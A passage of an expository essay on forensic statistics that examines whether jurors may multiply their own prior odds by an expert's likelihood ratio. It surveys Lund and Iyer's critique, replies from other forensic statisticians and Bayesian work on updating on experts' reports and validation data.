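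Lund and Iyer give "margin of error" a meaning that fits this concern. They agree that no ratio is correct for everyone. But they say that an expert who offers a ratio for a juror to use is in effect trying to measure what that juror's own ratio would be after a careful review of everything the expert considered. The error is the difference between the two ratios. This difference is meaningful even if all probabilities are personal, but the expert cannot calculate it without knowing the juror's weights and assumptions. The pyramid can be used as a substitute because it shows how much the ratio changes across the models that a reasonable juror might accept.

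## Multiplying one person's prior odds by another person's likelihood ratio

A juror who multiplies their own prior odds by an expert's likelihood ratio in effect assumes that the expert's ratio equals their own.

### Three equations

With J for the juror and X for the expert, as before, Bayes' rule gives one equation for each person:

$$\text{posterior odds}_J = \text{LR}_J \times \text{prior odds}_J$$

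$$\text{posterior odds}_X = \text{LR}_X \times \text{prior odds}_X$$

The hybrid equation takes one term from each person:

$$\text{posterior odds}_J = \text{LR}_X \times \text{prior odds}_J$$

In 2017 Lund and Iyer wrote that replacing the juror's equation with the hybrid has "no basis in Bayesian decision theory", which is a theory of how one person should decide under uncertainty. The arguments for Bayes' rule concern the consistency of a single person's opinions. De Finetti's bookmaker can guarantee a loss for a juror whose own betting prices conflict with each other. If the juror's prices conflict only with the expert's, the bookmaker can profit by trading with both of them, but neither is certain to lose. So coherence gives the juror no reason to adopt the expert's number.

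In the table of invented numbers for the burglary case, the glazier on the jury started with odds of 0.1. Their likelihood ratio was only 20 because of what they knew about local windows, so their posterior odds were 2, a probability of 0.67. The expert's likelihood ratio was 500. The hybrid equation multiplies the glazier's prior odds by the expert's likelihood ratio, which gives posterior odds of 500 × 0.1 = 50, a probability of 0.98. This calculation leaves out the glazier's knowledge of local windows, although nobody has given a reason to doubt it.

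Lund and Iyer accept that a juror may reasonably use the expert's likelihood ratio if it is close enough to the juror's own. They also do not want to keep likelihood ratios out of court. In a 2017 press release from NIST, their employer, Lund objected only to making the ratio the default or exclusive way for experts to pass on information.

One defence of the hybrid is that jurors don't know decision theory, so a trained expert should work out the likelihood ratio for them. Lund and Iyer reply that they have found no basis for presuming that the expert's ratio follows the theory better than the unquantified impression of a juror who has heard the underlying information presented well. That is a fair answer about coherence, but it is less convincing about accuracy, since a juror's impression of a faint DNA mixture could easily be much worse than an expert's number. On that argument, though,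 the reason for using the number is the expert's better record, so the juror needs some evidence of it.

### Texts that recommend the hybrid

In their 2022 article, Lund and Iyer collected passages that they think promote the hybrid equation. The clearest comes from Bernard Robertson and G. Vignaux, who in 1992 told courts in paternity cases to multiply the prior odds by the likelihood ratio of the blood or DNA evidence. They said the expert should tell the court that, however likely it thinks paternity is on the other evidence, "my evidence multiplies the odds X times". In 2018, Biedermann, Bozza and Taroni suggested similar wording for cases of disputed authorship. The expert would tell recipients that, whatever odds they start with, "my findings multiply those odds by one thousand".

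Other passages imply the hybrid by omission. In a 2020 review, for example, John Buckleton and colleagues gave the scientist the job of assigning the likelihood ratio and left the prior and posterior odds to the fact-finders, without mentioning that fact-finders also need a likelihood ratio of their own. Lund and Iyer compare this to telling people that they should have coffee and that your job is to make it, then bringing them a cup and expecting them to go and make their own.

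Forensic writers have continued to use the formula this way. *Providing a Forensic Expert Opinion on the "Degree of Force"* (2021) advises pathologists and anthropologists to focus on the likelihood ratio and leave the prior and posterior odds alone, because the posterior odds equal the prior odds times "the" ratio. *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* (2024) gives an example in which 100,000 guns are equally suspect and a likelihood ratio of 10,000 produces posterior odds of 1 to 10 for any one gun, but it does not say whose prior odds or whose ratio these are. Bozza, Taroni and Aitken's 2026 defence of subjectivity also gives three judges different prior odds but a single likelihood ratio.

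Cuellar (2025), in *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony*, is more explicit. She writes out the hybrid equation with the labels "DM" (decision-maker) and "Expert", and recommends that the decision-maker use the expert's ratio directly. She also mentions Lund and Iyer's objection and says further work should examine what changes if decision-makers form their own ratios.

Cuellar attributes the equation to Lindley. Lindley's reply to Shafer supports her, because in it the jury multiplies its odds by the ratio of the scientist's probabilities. But Lund and Iyer can quote a later passage, from the 2013 edition of *Understanding Uncertainty*, where Lindley wrote that the calculation in court "needs your likelihood ratio".

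### Two experts, one juror

Suppose a juror has prior odds of 1 to 100 on H1. One expert examines the evidence and reports a likelihood ratio of 1,000. A second expert examines the same evidence with a different model and reports 50. The hybrid equation gives the juror posterior odds of 10 (a probability of 0.91) with the first ratio and 0.5 (a probability of 0.33) with the second, but the juror cannot hold both probabilities at once.

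Multiplying the prior odds by both ratios would give odds of 500, but this treats one piece of evidence as two. If the ratios are averaged instead, whether H1 ends up more probable than H2 depends on the experts' arbitrary choice to state their ratios in favour of H1 or H2. The average of 1,000 and 50 in favour of H1 is 525, which gives posterior odds of 5.25. Stated in favour of H2, the same ratios are 0.001 and 0.02. Their average is 0.0105, which corresponds to a ratio of about 95 in favour of H1 and posterior odds of 0.95.

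Lund and Iyer conclude that the juror must form their own ratio from everything both experts have said. They add that the same is true when there is only one expert. The hybrid equation then gives a single answer, but a second competent expert might have reported a different ratio. In the federal case where STRmix gave a ratio of 24 and TrueAllele gave more than a million, no one would have seen the disagreement if the laboratory had run only one of the programs.

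### When the prior and the ratio share an assumption

Mixing two people's numbers can also cause an error when both make the same kind of guess. Cuellar's main example, adapted from a real case, involves a murdered man whose jacket had lost a zip pull. A year later the police found a matching pull in the defendant's garden. A shop employee testified to ordering five million zips of this kind. H1 is the hypothesis that the pull came from the victim's jacket.

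To calculate a likelihood ratio, somebody must estimate how many zip pulls in the state did *not* match. Cuellar guesses 500 million, 100 times as many as did, for a total of 505 million. A pull from elsewhere would then match with probability 5/505, so the ratio is 101. Without the match, any pull in the state might have been the one in the garden, so her prior odds are 1 to 505 million. Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of 1 to 5 million.

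The posterior odds do not depend on the guess of the total if the same person's guess is used in both the prior odds and the likelihood ratio, although Cuellar warns that they might be sensitive to it. If the total is N, the likelihood ratio is N divided by 5 million and the prior odds are 1 to N, so N cancels. The posterior odds are 1 to 5 million because five million other pulls would match equally well.

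This cancellation fails in the hybrid equation. Suppose the expert guesses as Cuellar did and reports a ratio of 101, while a juror thinks there were only ten times as many non-matching pulls, for a total of 55 million. The juror's own ratio would be 11, giving posterior odds of 11 to 55 million, or 1 to 5 million again. If the juror uses the expert's 101 instead, the odds become 101 to 55 million, or about 1 to 545,000. That is about nine times too high, although either person would have reached the right answer alone. Here the odds remain tiny and the error is harmless, but with a rarer zip and fewer suspects it might not be.

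### Counting a confession twice

The expert's ratio may also contain evidence that the juror has already used. Suppose the police find a smudged fingerprint and the defendant has confessed. H1 is that the defendant left the print. A juror starts with odds of 1 to 1,000, gives the confession a likelihood ratio of 20, and would give the print a ratio of 50. If the two items do not overlap, the juror's posterior odds should be

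$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times 20 \times 50 = 1$$

which is a probability of 0.5.

Now suppose that the fingerprint examiner has read about the confession and lets it increase the reported strength of the print. In the worst case, the examiner reports a ratio that covers both items, 20 × 50 = 1,000. The juror, who knows about the confession from the trial, multiplies by 20 for the confession and by 1,000 for the print. The posterior odds are 20, a probability of 0.95. The juror has counted the confession twice, so it has multiplied the odds by 400 instead of 20. Even if the confession only raised the examiner's figure from 50 to 200, the juror would end at odds of 4, a probability of 0.8.

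An expert can know about a confession without causing this error. When a juror has already counted the confession, Bayes' rule requires the likelihood ratio for the print to take it as given. The examiner should ask how probable the print's features would be under each proposition, supposing that the defendant confessed, and the ratio may well still be 50. The mistake is to report the combined support that the confession and the print give H1 as though it came from the print alone. A juror who hears only "1,000" cannot tell which calculation the examiner made, and an examiner who works by judgement may not know either. Cuellar says that the case information an expert uses should be relevant to the forensic task, to avoid this kind of bias.

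### Whether anyone defends the hybrid

Eleven forensic scientists, statisticians and lawyers answered the 2017 article in *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"* (Gittelson, Berger and colleagues, 2018), calling its main argument a straw man. They agreed that the hybrid equation is indefensible and stated that "a trier of fact must assign their own LR". They said that to their knowledge nobody had suggested otherwise, and complained that Lund and Iyer gave no reference for the supposed recommendation.

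They also described how they think a trial works. The expert reports the findings and a likelihood ratio, and explains the propositions, the methods and how well those methods have performed. Lawyers then cross-examine the expert, who may have to respond to other scientists or consider further propositions. Finally, the jurors accept, reject or modify the expert's ratio, though they are unlikely to think explicitly in odds. On this account, a juror who uses the expert's ratio has adopted it as their own.

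This is a reasonable picture of a good trial, and it narrows the dispute considerably. But the claim that nobody recommends the swap is hard to sustain. Bernard Robertson, one of the eleven, advised experts in 1992 to say that their evidence multiplies the court's odds. Lund and Iyer point out that eight of the eleven also signed the 2020 review that left out the fact-finder's ratio. Aitken and Nordgaard openly defended transferring the expert's ratio to the fact-finder in the same year as the response.

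The older texts can be read more charitably. Experts used to announce that a fibre or a print came from the defendant, which requires a prior probability that they should not have supplied. Robertson and other reformers wanted to stop this, and they used "my evidence multiplies the odds" to tell experts not to supply a prior. Reformers focused on that problem might easily not have asked what the listener should do with the expert's likelihood ratio. That would explain how they could write such sentences and sincerely deny that they supported the hybrid. But a juror who hears the sentence is still being told to multiply their own odds by the expert's ratio.

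Gittelson and colleagues also do not say how a juror who may "accept, reject or modify" a reported likelihood ratio should choose the modified value. A juror who half trusts a reported ratio of 1,000 could reduce it to 500, 30 or 2. Even accepting the ratio needs a justification, because doing so is coherent only if the juror thinks the expert was 1,000 times as likely to report that figure if H1 is true as if H2 is true.

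Gittelson and colleagues further object that Lund and Iyer's argument, if valid, would apply to anything an expert tells a court. That seems right, but it doesn't count against the argument. A juror who hears "the glass came from this window" must also decide how far to believe it. The likelihood ratio differs because it comes with a formula to put it in. Gittelson and colleagues also had a more practical worry, that courts would turn away from likelihood ratios and back to experts who simply declare a match. The argument had come up in an Australian case within 11 days of publication.

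Morrison's (2017) response to the NIST press release also used the phrase "straw man", but for a different reason. He thought Lund and Iyer were attacking experts who make up ratios from untested judgement, while many forensic statisticians calculate them from relevant data. He gives the example of a blond offender and a blond suspect. The expert might calculate how typical blond hair is in Beijing while the jury assumes that the figure is for Stockholm. If, say, one person in 1,000 is blond in Beijing and one in two in Stockholm, the ratio is 1,000 for Beijing but only 2 for Stockholm. Morrison recommends that the expert state the population clearly, so that the jury can decide whether it is the right one.

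Morrison would let jurors rely on the reported ratio if they find the expert's choices reasonable and if tests on samples of known origin show that the system performs well enough. If they think it performs only fairly well, they may use a more cautious value. So Morrison, too, has jurors judge the number before using it, and he trusts it because of the test results. Lund and Iyer also want jurors to rely on such results, so the two sides disagree less about what jurors need than their exchange of "straw man" charges suggests.

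### Splitting the background information

Aitken and Nordgaard use algebra to defend the practice in a two-page article from 2018. They argue that the expert and the fact-finder know different things, that each should supply the part of Bayes' rule that their knowledge suits, and that combining the parts gives the right answer. They call this "an excellent method" for transferring information. In a review from the same year, Aitken repeats the result and says that differences in background information do not affect the posterior odds.

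To check this, let C stand for the information that both people have, F for what only the fact-finder knows, and S for what only the scientist knows. Imagine one person who knows all of it. That person's version of Bayes' rule is

$$\frac{\Pr(H_1 \mid E, C, F, S)}{\Pr(H_2 \mid E, C, F, S)} = \frac{\Pr(E \mid H_1, C, F, S)}{\Pr(E \mid H_2, C, F, S)} \times \frac{\Pr(H_1 \mid C, F, S)}{\Pr(H_2 \mid C, F, S)}$$

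Aitken and Nordgaard want to reach

$$\frac{\Pr(H_1 \mid E, C, F, S)}{\Pr(H_2 \mid E, C, F, S)} = \frac{\Pr(E \mid H_1, C, S)}{\Pr(E \mid H_2, C, S)} \times \frac{\Pr(H_1 \mid C, F)}{\Pr(H_2 \mid C, F)}$$

where the likelihood ratio uses only the scientist's information and the prior odds use only the fact-finder's. (Aitken's review accidentally swaps the two labels, so that its formula gives the ratio to the fact-finder and the prior to the scientist.) Getting from the first line to the second means deleting F from the ratio and S from the prior odds. Two conditions are enough to allow this:

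- Given either proposition and the expert's information, the evidence is independent of what only the fact-finder knows. In symbols, Pr(E | H₁, C, F, S) = Pr(E | H₁, C, S), and the same for H₂.
- The expert's extra information does not alter the prior odds, so that they are the same given C, F and S as they are given C and F.

The condition on the evidence is often plausible. If you already knew whether the glass came from the broken window, you would learn nothing more about its refractive index from the neighbour's glimpse of a figure in the garden. But if the jurors, unlike the expert, have heard that the defendant swept up a friend's broken window of the same make the day before the burglary, a match is quite likely even if the glass did not come from the burgled house. If the expert's ratio of 500 came from probabilities of 0.5 under H1 and 0.001 under H2, and the friend's window raises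 the second probability to 0.25, the ratio falls to 2. A juror who had prior odds of 0.1 after hearing about the friend's window should end with odds of 0.2, but would end with odds of 50 by using the expert's ratio.

The condition on the prior odds can also fail. The laboratory's paperwork might show that the officer who collected the broken glass also packed the defendant's clothes. Anyone who learned this would think it more probable that the fragments came from the window, though for an innocent reason. If nobody tells the jurors, their prior odds do not reflect it.

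### The two coins

Aitken and Nordgaard justified deleting F differently. In the derivation that Lund and Iyer reproduce, they say that the evidence is independent of what only the fact-finder knows, and leave out "given either proposition and the expert's information". Lund and Iyer show with two fair coins that this is not enough. Let A be the event that the first coin lands heads, B that the second lands heads, and D that both land the same way. A and B are independent, because neither coin affects the other. But

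$$\Pr(A \mid D) = \tfrac{1}{2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Pr(A \mid B, D) = 1$$

If you know that the coins match and you learn that the second is heads, you know that the first is heads too. Two things can therefore be independent in general and completely dependent once you know a third.

In a trial, the assumption without the "given" is also usually false. The first juror in the burglary case, who gave H1 a probability of 1/11 and had a likelihood ratio of 100, should have expected a match with probability 1/11 × 0.5 + 10/11 × 0.005, or about 5%. For the juror who believed the defendant and had prior odds of 0.01, that probability should have been about 1%. Testimony that makes H1 more probable also makes a match more probable, so the match cannot be independent of the testimony. Aitken and Nordgaard needed the conditional version, which is sufficient for their step and much easier to believe.

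Lund and Iyer conclude that the argument amounts to assuming that the hybrid holds if it holds. This is too harsh, because one can examine the two conditions above in a particular case, for example by asking whether any testimony bears on the refractive index of stray glass. They also misstate what the derivation requires. Two of the four conditions they list require that the expert's extra information make no difference to the probabilities of H1 and H2 once E is known. That would make the expert's knowledge useless to a fact-finder who had seen the measurements, and the equation does not require it.

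Their four conditions would not be enough either. They hold if the expert's only extra knowledge is a rough first reading of the fragments, which adds nothing once the final measurement E is known. But the rough reading alters the prior odds of someone who has not yet seen E, so the hybrid would leave out whatever support that reading gave.

### One Pr for two people

Even with the right conditions, the derivation concerns a single person. It uses the same unsubscripted Pr from beginning to end, so every probability in it has the same owner. If that owner is the juror, the likelihood ratio in the result is

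$$\frac{\Pr_J(E \mid H_1, I_X)}{\Pr_J(E \mid H_2, I_X)}$$

This is the ratio the *juror* would have given the expert's information. It equals the expert's own ratio only if the two would judge the evidence alike given that information, a third condition that is unstated in the derivation.

For an objectivist the condition holds automatically, because the same information should give everyone the same probability. Aitken and Nordgaard's argument is much stronger on that view, but Aitken has since co-written a defence of subjectivity, the 2022 review *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation*. It treats all probabilities as personal and concludes that likelihood ratios must be personal too. Anyone who accepts this needs a reason to expect the juror and the expert to agree.

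Aitken and Nordgaard could try to put all the expert's judgements into the background information, including the choice of statistical model. Two people who accept the same model will calculate the same ratio, but the juror may not want to accept the expert's model. In the coin example, B would agree with A that heads has probability 0.5 *if the device is fair*, but he still says 0.6 because he isn't sure that it is. Lund and Iyer make the same objection to the hybrid. The hybrid has jurors treat the expert's modelling choices as facts, and do so before hearing what they are.

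The result also describes someone who knows everything that both people know, but jurors do not acquire the expert's training and data by hearing a number. If all three conditions hold, the hybrid gives jurors the posterior odds that they would have if they had that training and data, which would be a very good outcome. But they would have to believe that the conditions hold, and they cannot learn that from the number itself.

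### Good's single judge

Lund and Iyer wrote in 2017 that they hoped forensic scientists would see the likelihood ratio as one possible tool for communicating with decision-makers. Aitken replied by citing I. J. Good's theorem that the value of evidence depends only on the likelihood ratio. Lund and Iyer report that Aitken and three colleagues made the same reply in a joint commentary.

Aitken's version of the proof needs a repair. It adds an irrelevant fact, T, which should leave the value of the evidence, E, unchanged. Aitken assumes that T is independent of E and of each proposition, and multiplies the probabilities on that basis. The two coins show why this assumption is too weak. Let E be heads on the first coin, T heads on the second, H1 that the coins land the same way and H2 that they land differently. T is then independent of E and of each proposition. By itself, E has a likelihood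 ratio of 1, since heads on the first coin is equally probable under H1 and H2. But E and T together prove H1, because the coins cannot both land heads if they land differently. Good required T to be independent of E and the propositions taken together, and with that requirement his theorem is sound.

The theorem does not settle the dispute, however, because it concerns how one person values evidence. Good himself presented it this way in the 1991 chapter that Lund and Iyer quote at length. He asked readers to imagine a trial by a single judge without a jury, where E was the evidence presented in court, I was the judge's background knowledge, and the probabilities were the judge's own. Under the theorem, the judge should therefore use a likelihood ratio. Lund and Iyer had never denied that, but were asking what a second person should say to the judge.

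Gittelson and colleagues draw a distinction that is missing from Aitken's reply. They hold that the value of evidence is logically a likelihood ratio, but that how to communicate it is open for discussion and does not depend on Bayesian theory. Good chose a single judge to avoid what he called "multisubjective probabilities", the probabilities of several people at once. He left that subject to others, though he thought it "a worthwhile topic".

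## How to revise a belief on hearing someone else's probability

For the problem he set aside, Good referred readers to a 1988 paper by the statistician Morris DeGroot, but the subjectivist answer is older. When an expert tells a juror "my likelihood ratio is 500", the juror learns that this expert said so. The statement may be more probable if H1 is true than if H2 is true, just as a match between glass fragments may be. It is therefore evidence, and Bayes' rule applies to it. If R is the expert's report, the juror needs

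$$\text{LR}_J = \frac{\Pr_J(R \mid H_1, I_J)}{\Pr_J(R \mid H_2, I_J)}$$

Both probabilities belong to the juror. The upper one is the juror's probability that the expert would say "500" if the fragments came from the broken window, and the lower one is the juror's probability that the expert would say it if they came from elsewhere. The formula does not require the ratio of the two to be 500. De Finetti, whom Lund and Iyer quote, called this kind of subjective judgement about somebody else's subjective judgement "subjective squared".

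### What a forecaster's 0.8 is worth

In 1968, *The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions* considered a decision maker who knows little about a subject and asks several experts for their probabilities. In the 1970s, Peter Morris worked out in detail how such a person should use Bayes' rule to take account of the answers, including when there are records of the experts' past performance. Forensic writers made little use of Morris's work until Lund and Iyer (2024), in *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations of Forensic Expert Opinions*, applied it to expert witnesses.

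Lindley reached the same position with the psychologist Amos Tversky and the decision analyst Rex Brown in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (1978). They imagine an investigator who hears a weather forecaster give rain a probability of 0.8. In what they call the external approach, the investigator treats the forecaster's number as data. The investigator works out the probability of rain *given that this forecaster says 0.8*, and should adopt 0.8 only if that is the answer.

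Suppose it has rained on only half the days to which a forecaster gave a probability of 2/3. Anyone who knows this can still use the forecasts by treating 2/3 as 1/2. A forecaster who always says 0.6 before a wet day and 0.4 before a dry one is even more useful, because anyone who knows this pattern can be certain of rain on hearing 0.6.

Lindley and colleagues also work through a less extreme case. The investigator starts with even odds on rain. The investigator expects the natural logarithm of the forecaster's odds to average 1 before wet days and −1 before dry days, and to vary around each average in a bell curve with variance 1.25. By Bayes' rule, the investigator should then multiply the forecaster's log odds by 2/1.25, or 1.6. A stated probability of 0.67 becomes 0.75, and 0.82 becomes 0.92. The investigator is more confident than the forecaster because this forecaster is too cautious.

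Simon French continued the discussion in the same journal in 1980 with *Updating of Belief in the Light of Someone Else's Opinion*. A juror who listens to an expert is in the same position as the investigator, although none of this work was about courts.

### An examiner who says "identified"

In their 2022 article, Lund and Iyer suppose that a glass examiner reports a category, "identified", instead of a number. Let p be the rate at which the examiner says this when H1 is true, and q the rate when H2 is true. The juror has never seen the examiner's record and assumes only that p is greater than q. All such pairs of rates seem equally credible to the juror.

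If someone picks two numbers at random between 0 and 1, the larger is 2/3 on average and the smaller is 1/3. The juror's probability of hearing "identified" is therefore 2/3 under H1 and 1/3 under H2, and the likelihood ratio is 2. A juror with prior odds of 0.1 moves only to odds of 0.2, even if the examiner feels certain, because the juror doesn't know how often the examiner feels certain and is wrong.

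Validation data can change this. Suppose that the examiner has taken tests in which somebody else knew the truth, and said "identified" in 95% of the tests where H1 was true and 5% of those where H2 was true. The juror can estimate each rate with the formula that B used for the coin, (h + 1)/(n + 2). (This drops the assumption that p is greater than q, but with results like these it hardly matters.)

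| Tests of each kind | "Identified" when H1 was true | "Identified" when H2 was true | Juror's likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 1 | 20/2 = 10 |
| 100 | 95 | 5 | 96/6 = 16 |
| 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 951/51 ≈ 18.6 |

As the number of tests grows, the ratio gradually approaches 0.95/0.05, or 19, so no particular number of tests changes the method from unvalidated to validated. Lund and Iyer therefore think a juror learns too little from hearing that a laboratory "validated" its method.

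The test results would have been the same wherever this defendant's glass came from, so their own likelihood ratio is 1. They affect the juror's conclusion only by changing how much weight the juror gives the report. This also means a juror can judge a report without understanding the science behind it. Lund and Iyer's example is a laser technique for analysing glass. A juror who doesn't know what its abbreviation stands for can still understand that experts using it made no false associations in 100 blind tests.

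Even a perfect record supports only a limited ratio if the juror relies on it alone. If an examiner said "identified" in all of 100 tests where H1 was true and in none of 100 where H2 was true, the juror would assign a ratio of 101. To reach a million this way, the juror would need about a million tests of each kind. Anyone who gives a report more weight than the examiner's record supports must have some other reason to think mistakes are rare, such as an understanding of how the method works.

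### Results from a real study

The 2024 article has a fingerprint examiner who can report an identification, an exclusion or an inconclusive result. The juror assumes that the examiner has some ability to tell matching prints from others, and that the three reports favour H1 to different degrees in the obvious order. From these assumptions alone, an identification has a ratio of 4. The juror then sees the results of a large published study of fingerprint examiners:

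| Prints compared | Identification | Inconclusive | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same finger (5,969) | 3,663 | 1,856 | 450 |
| Different fingers (4,083) | 6 | 455 | 3,622 |

With three possible reports, the formula for each rate becomes (h + 1)/(n + 3). The juror's ratio for an identification is

$$\frac{3{,}664/5{,}972}{7/4{,}086} \approx 358$$

Dividing the raw percentages would give 418. The difference is noticeable even after 10,000 comparisons because it depends on only six false identifications, and adding one to six makes a false identification look appreciably more common.

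An "inconclusive" report can be evidence, and it can favour opposite sides in different branches of forensic science. In this study, examiners gave it for 31% of the pairs from the same finger and 11% of the others, a ratio of about 2.8 in favour of H1. Lund and Iyer also cite a study of cartridge cases, in which examiners said "inconclusive" for 11 of 1,090 pairs fired by the same gun and 735 of 2,180 pairs fired by different guns. That ratio is about 1/33, which is fairly strong evidence for the defence. Some laboratories restrict when an examiner may report an exclusion, which affects these rates, so a juror would also need to know the laboratory's policy.

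### Why a reported billion may count for 2

An expert's numerical likelihood ratio could be any positive number, so the juror cannot simply count how often each one occurs. In Lund and Iyer's model, the juror converts each reported ratio to a power of ten, so 100 becomes 2 and a billion becomes 9. The juror assumes that these powers form a bell curve under each proposition, but does not know either curve's centre or width.

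A normal-gamma distribution expresses uncertainty about the centre and the variance at once. It uses a gamma distribution for one over the variance and, for a given variance, a normal distribution for the centre. Statisticians like it because it can be updated with simple formulas when test results arrive. The juror in the example guesses that the centres are 5 under H1 and −5 under H2, with a standard deviation of 10 for each curve, and gives each guess only the weight of a single observation.

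Averaging over all this uncertainty produces a curve with much fatter tails than the bell curve, the t-distribution with one degree of freedom. For a report of x, the juror's likelihood ratio works out as

$$\text{LR}_J = \frac{200 + (x+5)^2}{200 + (x-5)^2}$$

A reported billion has x = 9, which gives a ratio of only 1.8. The ratio reaches its maximum of 2 at x = 15. Beyond that, larger reports have less effect, and a report of 10¹⁰⁰ gives a ratio of about 1.2.

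The decline occurs because the juror doesn't know how widely the expert's reports scatter. A report of 100 is 95 from one centre and 105 from the other, so it is almost equally improbable under both propositions, and the juror learns mainly that this expert's reports scatter widely. If the juror had been sure of the centres and of the standard deviation of 10, the ratio for a report of x would have been e^(x/10), which keeps growing with x and is about 22,000 for a report of 100.

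Lund and Iyer call the decline "somewhat counter-intuitive" but irrelevant to their point, since they chose the model for easy calculation. But the decline seems a sensible reaction to a wild claim from a stranger. Lindley (1983), in *Reconciliation of Probability Distributions*, also saw advantages in t-distributions over normal ones for incorporating other people's estimates.

Test results restore the expert's influence. In the example, the expert's reports average 8 in tests where H1 was true and −12.5 in tests where H2 was true, with a standard deviation of 5 in both. Applying the updating formulas to a reported billion gives these ratios:

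| Tests of each kind | Juror's ratio for a reported billion |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 |
| 10 | 64 |
| 100 | 3,100 |
| No limit | 10,100 |

Even after unlimited testing, the juror treats the expert's reported ratio of a billion as only about 10,000, because the tests have shown that the expert exaggerates. Under H2, a report of 9 is 4.3 standard deviations above this expert's average. That is rare, but far less rare than a ratio of a billion would require.

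The same approach answers Berger and Slooten, who asked how anyone could rationally update on a likelihood ratio reported as an interval. A juror who hears "between 100 million and 10 billion" can ask how probable that report would be under each proposition. If two experts disagree, the juror can ask how probable the pair of reports would be under each proposition. Neither case is a problem in principle, because the juror never puts an expert's number directly into Bayes' rule.

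### When 500 should count as 500

A juror's ratio for a report can also equal the number reported. To see when, let e stand for a finding that the expert might make, such as a particular pair of measurements. Write f₁(e) and f₂(e) for the expert's probabilities of that finding under H1 and H2. The expert reports r = f₁(e)/f₂(e), calculated correctly and stated honestly. Now suppose that the juror has the same probabilities for the findings. The juror's probability of hearing "r" under H1 is the sum of f₁(e) over every finding that would lead the expert to report r. For each of those findings f₁(e) = r × f₂(e), so

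$$\Pr_J(\text{"}r\text{"} \mid H_1) = \sum f_1(e) = r \sum f_2(e) = r \times \Pr_J(\text{"}r\text{"} \mid H_2)$$

Dividing by the juror's probability of the report under H2 shows that the likelihood ratio of the report "r" is r.

For example, suppose that either of two findings would lead the expert to report a likelihood ratio of 10. One has probability 0.40 under H1 and 0.04 under H2, and the other has 0.20 and 0.02. The report "10" then has probability 0.60 under H1 and 0.06 under H2. The ratio of these is also 10, so the juror does not need to know which finding the expert made.

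Lindley and colleagues found that an investigator with even prior odds should adopt the forecaster's number exactly when the variance of the forecaster's log odds is twice their average before wet days. They wrote that they knew "no simple interpretation" of this requirement, but the reasoning above explains it. If the forecaster also starts from even odds, the forecaster's odds are a likelihood ratio. If the two also share the same probabilities for the evidence, the investigator must use that ratio unchanged. A log likelihood ratio that follows a bell curve can be used unchanged only if its variance is twice its average. In the earlier example, the forecaster's log odds had an average of 1 and a variance of 1.25 instead of 2, so the investigator had to adjust the forecasts.

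The glazier on the burglary jury does not satisfy the condition, because local knowledge leads the glazier to give a match under H2 a higher probability than the expert does. If the glazier can infer exactly how close the match was from the expert's reported ratio of 500, the glazier's own ratio for the report is 20, the same as for the match itself.

A juror who shares the expert's probabilities is justified in adopting the expert's likelihood ratio, but sharing them is not necessary. The juror need only believe that this expert says "500" 500 times as often when H1 is true as when H2 is true. Lund and Iyer overlook this when they describe equality between the expert's ratio and the juror's as "exceedingly coincidental at best". A juror can trust the expert's reports in this way while knowing nothing about the model behind them, much as people trust a thermometer. Believing the reports are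 this reliable is a strong assumption, though, and hearing the number gives the juror no grounds for it.

### Deferring to an expert

Philosophers have studied similar conditions under the name of deference. In 1988 Haim Gaifman defined an expert, for a given person, as someone whose probabilities that person would adopt on learning them. In symbols, Pr(A | the expert's probability of A is x) = x, where Pr is the person's own probability. Lindley and colleagues had already set the same condition for adopting a forecast.

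A juror who knows things that the expert does not would be wrong to adopt the expert's probability. In the burglary case, the expert had prior odds of 0.002 and a likelihood ratio of 500, which gave a probability of 0.50 that the fragments came from the window. A juror who adopted 0.50 would be ignoring the testimony of the neighbour and the defendant.

Ned Hall (2004) distinguished deferring to people because they have more information than you from deferring to them because they are better at judging what information shows. If you trust only their judgement, you should want to know what probability they would give if they also had your evidence. A juror who adopts an expert's likelihood ratio defers in a similar way, but only on how probable the glass findings are under each proposition, and still decides how far to believe the neighbour.

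Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, propose a simple rule for people who regard each other as reliable and have independent evidence. They call it Upco, short for "updating on the credences of others", where a credence is a personal probability. You multiply your odds by the other person's:

$$\text{your new odds} = \text{your old odds} \times \text{the other person's odds}$$

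For example, one doctor gives a probability of 0.97 that a dosage is correct, and an equally qualified colleague independently says 0.96. Their odds are about 32 to 1 and 24 to 1. Multiplying these gives nearly 800 to 1, so after hearing each other's opinion both doctors should have a probability above 0.998. Averaging would give 0.965, which would make the first doctor less confident even though the colleague agrees. Easwaran and colleagues think agreement should increase confidence here, and this is surely right when the opinions are independent.

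They present the rule as a shortcut and regard Bayes' rule as the correct standard for anyone able to apply it. The two give the same answer if you think the probability of your colleague reporting q is proportional to q when the statement is true and to 1 − q when it is false. The report's likelihood ratio is then q/(1 − q), which is the colleague's odds.

A report of 0.5 therefore leaves your opinion unchanged. This makes sense if the colleague started from even odds, but not in the burglary case, where the expert's final probability was 0.50. A juror using Upco would learn nothing from glass evidence that the expert thinks multiplies the odds by 500. A juror who knew that the expert started at 0.002 could recover the 500 by dividing the expert's final odds of 1 by 0.002. Easwaran and colleagues allow for this sort of correction in more general versions of the rule. In court, it is simpler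 for the expert to report a likelihood ratio, which leaves out the expert's prior odds on H1.

### Whether a juror could reason this way

Lund and Iyer admit that real recipients are unlikely to do the calculations in their examples. Easwaran and colleagues show that if two other people each give probabilities, in steps of a tenth, for the combinations of two statements, a listener who wants to be ready for every report must consider over 300,000 possibilities. They add that someone who has just met an expert can hardly have had prior beliefs about what that expert would say. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Pooling, Products, and Priors*, likewise accept that treating an opinion as evidence is sometimes not feasible, and look for a simpler method that gives the same results. According to *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024), laypeople can sometimes use Upco to resolve disagreements between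 experts.

A juror who hears one expert on two propositions has a much easier task than the general one. With the fingerprint table, the juror needs to compare 61% with 0.15%, and a lawyer could do the division aloud. A numerical report is harder to weigh because tests may contain few reports close to the one in the case. But even a juror who does no arithmetic can ask how often this expert would say the same thing if the proposition were false, and give less weight to an expert who cannot answer.

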